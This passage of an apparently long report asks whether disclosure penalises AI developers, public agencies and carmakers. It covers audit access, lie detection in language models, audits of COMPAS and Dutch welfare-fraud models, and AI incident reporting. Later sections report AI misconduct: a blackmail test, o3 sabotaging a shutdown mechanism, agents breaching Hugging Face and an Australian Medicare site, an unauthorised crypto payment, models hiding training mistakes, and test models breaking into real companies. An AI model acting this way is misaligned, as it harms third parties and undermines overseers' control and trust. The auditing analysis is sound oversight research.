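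| Outside-the-box (code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results) | Checks of the data, the methods and the safeguards, and better-aimed tests |

An open-weight model gives outsiders white-box access but not necessarily the ability to search its training data, so the developer can still be opaque about where that data came from.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are unreliable for finding rare failures, because nobody can try every possible input. Developers who know the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers mainly review auditing methods and explain why deeper access should help, but they do not measure how many more faults auditors find with it.

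An experiment cited by Goyal and colleagues comes close to such a measurement. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to discover it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This is strong evidence that access can matter, but the experiment included too few teams to show how often it does.

Goyal and colleagues then measured the effect more systematically in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could access. The results differed sharply by task.

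The first audit's task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, a common measure of unfairness. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 where the auditing network was large enough to use them. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The predictions already contain the information an auditor needs for this estimate, so keeping the weights private would not hide this kind of unfairness from outsiders who could send enough queries.

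In the second audit, a dishonest developer replaced the model's real response to a query with its response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. The average score rose by 0.08 when they could also see the model's raw score behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the internal layer closest to the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. A developer that shows auditors only predictions could escape detection in this setting, and even auditors with full access found many manipulated responses hard to recognise.

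In the third audit, researchers tried to detect lies told by four language models. They used open-weight models because they needed to examine the models' internals. The same test would be impossible on a closed model without the developer's help.

| What the auditor had | Score for detecting lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
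| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Most of the benefit came from the first internal layer, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer could therefore give auditors most of what they need for this task without handing over the whole model. With 3,000 transcripts, access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text alone.

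These findings qualify the earlier worked example, in which auditors found five times as many faults in the transparent product for the same effort. With enough queries, the detection gap could almost disappear for some kinds of unfairness. For manipulated responses, auditors could find no faults if the developer revealed only predictions. An audit that covered both would make the opaque product look better overall, but only because auditors missed the manipulated responses. The size of the gap for commercial systems remains uncertain because the scores do not translate directly into shares of faults found, and two of the three audits used small, artificial models.

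Deeper access can also make auditors too confident. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new types. For one type, in which a model deliberately gave a different answer from its usual one, access to internal layers made detection slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor who relied on such a detector could inspect a transparent system's internals, find no sign of lying and wrongly conclude that the model was honest.

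## Public agencies that opened their algorithms to inspection

Government agencies also use algorithms to make decisions about people. Public-records laws require agencies to give their documents to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies, such as one protecting personal data. Auditors can therefore obtain material from an agency that would rather not release it. But some agencies resist requests harder than others, so auditors still get more material from those that cooperate.

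Four cases can be followed from disclosure to aftermath: a Florida county's risk scores for criminal defendants, a Pennsylvania county's child-welfare tool, and welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. They can show how openness leads to criticism, but not how often, because these agencies became well known only after someone found a fault, and an agency with a clean result would rarely become a case study. Public agencies have no sales to lose, so their penalty for disclosure would be bad publicity, legal trouble or a cancelled project.

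### COMPAS risk scores in Florida

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news outlet ProPublica, reported that the tool's mistakes differed by race.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular risk-assessment tools in the country. They chose Broward County because it was large, used the scores in pretrial release decisions, and was in a state with strong open-records laws.

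The county sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists matched these with criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Of the people assessed before trial, 7,214 had records long enough to apply this measure. The journalists treated medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
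|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected the analysis and defended the scores with different measures. The last row partly supports this defence, since a higher-risk score meant roughly the same for both groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the research that followed, including proofs that a tool cannot meet several popular definitions of fairness at once. If one group reoffends more often, a score that means the same for both groups will usually produce unequal error rates. The debate advanced because outsiders could analyse the data, which supported both sides.

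Northpointe had disclosed little, but one customer's openness was enough to expose its product, and much of the criticism fell on the company. According to ProPublica, Northpointe shared the basics of its formula just before publication but kept the calculations secret.

Rival tools got less attention, although at least one had a similar documented fault. ProPublica's method note cites a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, in which a competing tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, wrongly classified 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white people. The note also cites a 2013 review of 19 tools, most of which had been tested for accuracy in only one or two American studies, often by their developers.

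ProPublica published the Broward data, which made it easy for others to study COMPAS again. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* notes that algorithmic fairness researchers adopted the data as a benchmark, a practice that others have criticized for ignoring how the courts work. Each study that uses the data adds to what is known about COMPAS in one county, but not to what is known about tools whose records nobody has released.

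### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool gives families a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the tool.

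Allegheny County's Department of Human Services invited scrutiny of its screening tool from the start. Its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists an ethical review from before the launch, a report on methods and two independent evaluations. The department also let the writer Virginia Eubanks into the agency, a decision it attributes to its commitment to "rigor, transparency and accountability". It later gave data to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

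The university's researchers found that the tool recommended a mandatory investigation for 32.5 per cent of Black children in neglect reports and 20.8 per cent of white children, according to Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). Staff disagreed with about a third of the scores, and their decisions reduced the gap. The county also confirmed that, for more than two years, staff had sometimes seen the wrong scores because of a technical fault, which it said it had fixed.

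The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports a similar gap for households. Under the county's rules, 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of others would have counted as high risk. The ACLU had the tool's weights and training data, so it could also rebuild the model without certain information. Juvenile probation records affected 27 per cent of the reports about Black households and 9 per cent of the rest. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 0.739 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. An auditor with black-box access could not have shown that these records added so little accuracy.

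The developers' candour also gave critics something to quote. In a footnote to a 2017 report, they called one threshold for choosing variables "rather arbitrary", and the ACLU begins its critique with that phrase. Developers who made the same choice without explaining it would have avoided this embarrassment.

The county called the university's research "hypothetical" because staff make the final decision, but did not dispute its figures. It also objected that the data were old. The researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. The county published rebuttals to the Associated Press and to Eubanks' book *Automating Inequality*. Eubanks (2018) answered that the department had mischaracterized the book and had admitted that the tool oversampled families on public assistance. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice but had received none when it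 published.

The criticism then reached the Justice Department. The Associated Press's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reports that civil rights lawyers there were examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Two people said the lawyers had cited an earlier AP investigation when urging them to file complaints. The article reports no finding of wrongdoing, and the county said the department had not contacted it. Allegheny County DHS still uses the tool.

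Openness is only one possible reason Allegheny County's tool drew so much attention. The tool was also the first of its kind in child welfare, and other places copied it. The Associated Press scrutinized agencies elsewhere too, obtaining the variables behind several agencies' tools, including some marked confidential. After the AP's first investigation, Oregon dropped a tool inspired by Allegheny's because of concerns about racial equity. Allegheny kept its tool, although it had published far more detail that critics could use than most agencies volunteer.

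### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 records requests to agencies across Europe. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) says that of the dozens of cities Lighthouse contacted, Rotterdam was "the only one willing to share the code behind its algorithm". It adds that Lighthouse did not choose the city for having an especially novel model. This account from the auditors is direct evidence that an agency's openness affects whether its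 system is audited.

Even so, the journalists struggled to get some of the material. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes a year-long dispute over the file that calculates the scores. The city argued, as agencies in the other countries did, that fraudsters could use such a file to game the system. The journalists replied that people cannot change their age, which influenced the scores most. Rotterdam released the file days after an appeal hearing in September 2022. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally left them in the code of some charts it sent. Other agencies quickly stopped communicating once they realized the journalists wanted to audit their systems.

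Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, explain how they tested the model. They made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic, and compared the scores. For example, everyone in one copy was a man and everyone in the other was a woman. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for an investigation:

- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed it.
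- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.
- Migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men.

The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

The city also withheld information about which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups. If migrant mothers broke the rules more often, part of the gap would reflect that difference. Fuller disclosure could therefore have made the city look better or worse. The data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

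Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It said its own tests had found similar bias, it had changed the variables four times, and it had stopped using the model in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits the investigation with forcing the suspension, but the journalists did not publish until March 2023. The criticism did lead the city to conclude that its language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

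Agencies that shared less still faced criticism, but their systems did not undergo this kind of test. The same series included a critical article about Denmark's system. When Amnesty International investigated that system, a contractor declined to give details, citing confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. France's benefits agency told Lighthouse that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken the agency to court.

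### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was developing a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in 2023, the city complied immediately. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes this to the city's confidence that it had built a fair system. The model was of a type designed to be explainable, used only 15 inputs and had been extensively tested for bias. The city's response fits the theory of unravelling, which predicts that developers who expect good results have the most reason to disclose.

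The journalists also wanted to examine Smart Check because it was built on ethical guidelines, and they had spent years covering badly designed systems. Privacy law prevented the city from giving them applicants' records, so they wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, and the staff sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

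The figures for the original model show how much a verdict can depend on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, share it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, which suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reweighted past cases in the training data, and the gap almost disappeared. But as with COMPAS, a model usually cannot be fair on all these measures at once. An agency that releases enough data to calculate them all should expect to fail at least one, while a closed agency can choose to publish only a measure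 it passes.

In mid-2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse's tests showed that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city said it had not checked for.

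Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, later told the council that such a biased pilot would have been very hard to justify. The journalists' findings were not published until June 2025, so their publication cannot have caused the decision. The city stopped the model because of its own monitoring, before the model became a permanent part of the welfare system.

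Caseworkers then went back to screening applicants, even though the city had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Cancelling a model with well-documented faults does not necessarily lead to a fairer process.

### What the agencies disclosed afterwards

If criticism makes agencies more secretive, we would expect these agencies to have disclosed less after auditors published their findings. The clearest sign of this comes from Rotterdam, which promised "maximum transparency" for its next model but declined to share details with the journalists during development. Amsterdam had released an unfinished model, so Rotterdam did not have to refuse. The criticism may have made Rotterdam more cautious, or the city may simply have wanted to finish the work first.

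Allegheny County mostly stayed open to inspection after its 2018 dispute with Eubanks. It published another independent evaluation in 2019 and gave the ACLU data in 2021. It also asked two outside ethicists to review its next model, Hello Baby, and published its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (Allegheny County DHS, 2020). The county was still explaining its risk models to the public after the reports of federal scrutiny (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

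The county has been much less open with the families it scores than with researchers. It does not tell families their scores, so they cannot check or contest them. The department's director said that sharing scores might discourage people from seeking help. Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share scores because officials there thought secrecy was unethical.

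Amsterdam continued to cooperate after its model failed. It ran the journalists' tests on the pilot data, and officials were still giving interviews in March 2025, two years after Rotterdam's bad publicity. The city disclosed less in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But it still says that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do, and it does not mention the pilot's results. The city may simply not have updated the rest of the text, but a reader who relied on the register would not learn why it abandoned the model.

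## Incident reports from carmakers and AI companies

Most of the public agencies disclosed their records because outsiders asked for them. Carmakers and AI companies also report failures themselves, either because a rule requires it or by choice. A company can report only the failures it notices, so one that monitors its products closely will report more than one that does not, even if their products are equally safe.

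### Hospitals that test more find more

Hospitals show how large this effect can be. Blood clots can form in the veins after surgery, and doctors use scans to look for them. American quality reports used hospitals' clot rates to measure quality of care, and payment schemes were about to do the same. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested whether the rates measured care or how hard each hospital looked for clots. They examined insurance claims for 954,926 hospital stays with major surgery at 2,786 hospitals and sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots.

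| | Group that scanned least | Group that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots found per 100 scans (approximate) | 16 | 8 |

The group that scanned most did about five times as many scans and recorded nearly three times as many clots. Some hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots, and the risk adjustment may not fully account for this. But another result suggests that this difference between patients is not the whole explanation. Hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, followed the rules for preventing clots slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5 against 93.3 per cent), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). If clot rates measured good care, the hospitals with better prevention should have recorded fewer clots.

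A hospital could therefore improve its published rate by scanning less, which would leave some patients with undetected clots. Ranking hospitals by clots per scan would instead make those that scanned least look worst. The hospitals that scanned most found about half as many clots per scan, probably because the others saved their scans for patients with obvious symptoms. Neither rate measures how many clots patients actually had.

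### Crash reports for automated driving

Crash counts for automated cars have the same weakness. Since 2021, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash can fall under the order if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA looks for patterns in the reports that may reveal a safety defect, so a company with many reports has more reason to expect an investigation.

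The agency simplified the order in June 2025 with a third amended version that gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the data collection for three years, with modifications.

NHTSA warns that a manufacturer's access to data may affect how many crashes it reports. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while others record little. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. When NHTSA first released the data, in June 2022, it noted that some companies could supply fuller reports sooner because their cars were connected. Tesla, whose cars are connected, accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes in that release. It also had many cars with these systems on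 the road, and the counts were not adjusted for distance driven.

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes involving their cars. One carmaker receives crash data automatically and learns of 90. The other relies on owners, lawyers and news reports, and learns of 30. The first appears three times as dangerous, and it could cut its count by two thirds by giving up its automatic data.

Manufacturers can take weeks to learn of even fatal crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal accident investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make clear that manufacturers that can receive data from their cars have a duty to use it to find and report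 crashes. Such a duty would remove the advantage of not looking for crashes, at least for manufacturers with connected cars.

Poor records can also keep a reported crash out of NHTSA's charts, because the agency now sorts crashes by the type of automation in use just before impact and leaves out reports that give the type as unknown. Duplicate reports can push the totals up. NHTSA notes that several companies may report the same crash, and that it sometimes lacks the information to match their reports.

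Waymo's total is also not comparable with Tesla's Level 2 total. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data, says the two technologies have different reporting requirements. And because Waymo runs its own fleet, it is much less likely to miss a crash than a company that sells private cars.

The two companies have also differed in what they publish. Waymo's website gives the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, lists their crashes, and compares their crash rates with those of human drivers. Tesla publishes its own figures for the distance driven per crash. But in 2025 it claimed that the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes were confidential, so NHTSA blacked them out in the public data.

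The order requires companies to report a crash even if they withhold the description, so withholding it doesn't lower their crash count, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge who was at fault. A description can show that another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, which helps the company, or that the robotaxi turned into traffic, which helps its critics. Waymo's openness therefore exposes it to more detailed criticism but lets it defend itself with evidence that outsiders can check.

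These reports support the claim that better data leads to more recorded crashes, but they don't show that carmakers respond by collecting less data. Carmakers also use cars' internet connections for repairs and software updates, so a lower crash count alone is unlikely to persuade them to stop connecting their cars.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

AI developers can also look worse because they test more. Anthropic's blackmail test of May 2025 is useful for studying how disclosure can hurt a developer because the scenario was fictional and the model harmed nobody. Any damage to Anthropic therefore came from publishing the result or from what people learned about the model.

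Goldman describes critics who said the report made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. This supports the argument that Anthropic was punished for publishing, because a rival that ran the same test and kept quiet would have faced no headlines. Anthropic also released the report on time.

However, some of the criticism concerned the model's behaviour. Much of the anger on social media was about another test in the same report, in which the model acted as a whistleblower and alerted the authorities to unethical use. Customers have reason to dislike a model that might report them, whether the company or an outsider discovers the behaviour. Other critics thought Anthropic's stricter safeguards for the model did not go far enough. That is a complaint about the product, although the critics needed the report to make it.

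OpenAI's experience that month suggests that outsiders may expose similar faults anyway. The company had just opened a website about its safety tests when Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test of OpenAI's o3 model. Palisade reported that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic had been able to describe its test and safeguards before the criticism began, while OpenAI had to respond to someone else's account. Comparing lost customers or contracts, rather than headlines, would show whether disclosing such a fault hurts a company more than having an outsider find it.

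### OpenAI's published cases

In 2026 OpenAI handled two incidents involving its agents very differently. When agents breached Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI followed its usual procedure for a security incident and told the public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. Other OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It had usually reported such cases in research publications.

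The two incidents caused problems for OpenAI for different reasons. Fifteen states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face breach be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. Prompt disclosure did not prevent this, but the main cause was probably the breach itself, which affected another company that could have disclosed it independently. The wiki posts caused no obvious harm, so the accusation that OpenAI's leaders had hidden them resulted mostly from the delay in disclosing them.

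In September 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for itself. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe a procedure in which any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- If the case needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12 business days.
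- Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer.

Employees can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide not to publish a case. OpenAI can also issue an early notice while it investigates, but legal and security obligations may delay the details. The cases most likely to have victims outside the company therefore have the most flexible deadline.

OpenAI adopted these rules voluntarily. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards, although some American states have begun to require incident reports. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A disused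 wiki full of posts fits neither category well. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. They include an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and the downloading of 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. Most of the cases were from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The four added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. The new deadlines would not have helped with those three, because they do not limit how long a case can go unnoticed. By contrast, OpenAI published a case from 6 October within ten days.

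OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, which is training in which a model learns from rewards. It should now find more cases even if its models behave no worse. A company with no published cases may have safer models, or it may monitor them less or not publish what it finds.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

One of OpenAI's incidents involved the Australian government. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, based on documents released in parliament:

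| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of training and test runs, so the first 54 days may largely reflect how hard it was to notice. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It then sent its warning to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after OpenAI's email and said it had happened on 18 July, a month later than the documents show.

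ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes complaints about both the breach and OpenAI's delay in reporting it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles objected that the agent had taken information without permission, although the government said the information included no personal data and was not particularly sensitive. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach and had reported it in an unacceptable way. The government closed the website, moved its data and started an inquiry into the breach, including whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI.

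In the ABC News report, neither leader criticizes OpenAI for coming forward, but disclosing the breach may still have left it worse off than a developer that kept a similar breach secret. Australian security agencies had not detected the breach, so without OpenAI's email there might have been no inquiry. The Coors brewery was in the same position when it reported emissions that Colorado would never have found. A faster report would have spared OpenAI the complaint about delay, but probably not the inquiry.

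Australia's response should give companies more reason to disclose AI breaches. The government plans to make reporting them mandatory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It also intends to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's rivals will have to follow the same rules, so this part of the response does not put OpenAI at a disadvantage for having disclosed.

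### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but Anthropic had accidentally left the models connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but had not tried to conceal what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, 2026; *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, 2026).

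The cost of these incidents would include any claims from the organisations whose systems the models entered. Those organisations could make claims no matter how they learned of the break-in. The cost of delay would depend on how long each developer knew about the break-in before telling them.

The harm from disclosure is harder to measure when a company's competitors disclose incidents too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* says that every major AI lab had reported such incidents. Customers alarmed by one company's report could not easily switch to a leading competitor that had reported none. The companies may all have lost public trust, but none clearly lost business to a competitor that had not disclosed incidents.

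Axios also reports that OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that its upcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If OpenAI loses sales because the model is late, the cause is its decision to act on what it found. The loss could look like a disclosure penalty, but OpenAI would lose those sales even if it had given no reason for the delay.

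Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an earlier apparent penalty. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic disclosed the first of its four incidents on 30 July, so those disclosures cannot have triggered the withdrawal, though an earlier disclosure could have played a part. Showing that the withdrawal was a penalty for disclosure would require evidence that officials spared an equally capable model whose developer had disclosed less. Lawfare's account of OpenAI suggests the opposite, since the company limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

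### AI incidents in SEC filings

Companies listed on American stock markets must also tell investors about important risks and events in their SEC filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often these filings mention AI incidents that are already public. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

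| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A later check of the three legal cases moved one of them into the top row, which would bring that row's total to five. The general language was often only loosely relevant. Of the 278 incidents in the general-language row, only 84 had a filing that covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that had no specific mention and found nothing their search had missed.

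Financial and legal trouble seem to explain most of the specific mentions. The property company Zillow reported losing about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported that restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company, cost $478 million. The filings specifically mentioned none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

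These gaps do not show that companies broke the law. The law requires companies to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can hurt people without affecting profits much. Companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or on their websites, neither of which the study searched.

The results provide little evidence about the disclosure penalty because the incidents were already public, so people could learn of them whether or not companies included them in their filings. The study also excluded 243 incidents involving private companies. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to sell shares to the public, which would bring them under these rules.

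Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, provide better evidence on how companies respond to incidents. They matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings from before and after each one. They checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They also counted reporting the incident itself as disclosure afterwards.

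| | Warned before the incident | Had not warned before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Did not disclose afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Companies that had already warned of a risk stopped doing so after 7 of 852 incidents, or 0.8 per cent. Those that had not warned of it began to do so after 99 of 1,049, or 9.4 per cent. If incidents generally made companies more secretive, the first figure should be higher.

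The second figure probably overstates how much incidents led to openness. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as an important risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025, so many companies would have added a warning anyway. Companies revised a warning to reflect a specific incident only about 1 per cent of the time. Warning that an AI system might cause harm is also much easier than admitting that it has.

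Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2 per cent of those that harmed society as a whole, such as by damaging the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and that nobody in particular can hold them to account for harms spread across society. On this view, companies have little reason to disclose such harms, even if they would face no special penalty for doing so.

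There is some evidence that investors reward early warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies that had admitted to weak accounting controls fared worse after a restatement, but those admissions described an existing fault. A warning about AI usually describes something that may happen, so it gives opponents less to use in court.

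Such warnings can become less informative when everyone gives them. Companies that warned investors about cyberattacks were once more likely to suffer one later. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their risk.

### Did criticism make companies more secretive?

OpenAI published more after critics attacked it in 2026 for its silence over the wiki posts. Within weeks of confirming the posts, it had set deadlines and begun to release further cases. Some of the six cases it published in September involved models concealing mistakes during training, which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. This counts against the idea that companies disclose only what others are about to expose. However, OpenAI was criticized for its silence, so its response does not show how a company reacts to criticism for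 being open.

Anthropic is a better test, because critics attacked it in 2025 for something it had disclosed voluntarily. It kept publishing system cards, and in 2026 it released its four incident reports and a 186-page report on its safeguards. Anthropic may be unusually willing to accept criticism, though. One of its product leaders told Goldman before the 2025 launch that the company shared its safety standards partly to pressure other labs.

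Goldman worried that other developers would learn from Anthropic's experience and say less about their own models. The incidents that Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 are weak evidence against this concern. A company whose systems an AI model has entered may notice and go public, which gives the developer a reason to disclose the incident first. Developers can much more easily keep an embarrassing result from an internal test secret.

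Readers also cannot tell from the number of published cases whether a company has become more open. If OpenAI recorded 20 cases one year and published 10, then recorded 100 the next year and published 19, it would have published almost twice as many cases, but the share would have fallen from 50% to 19%. An invited auditor with access to the records of every case employees flagged under OpenAI's new procedure could check how many the company published, how long it took, and whether the share fell after bad publicity.

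## How scorecards and laws treat missing information

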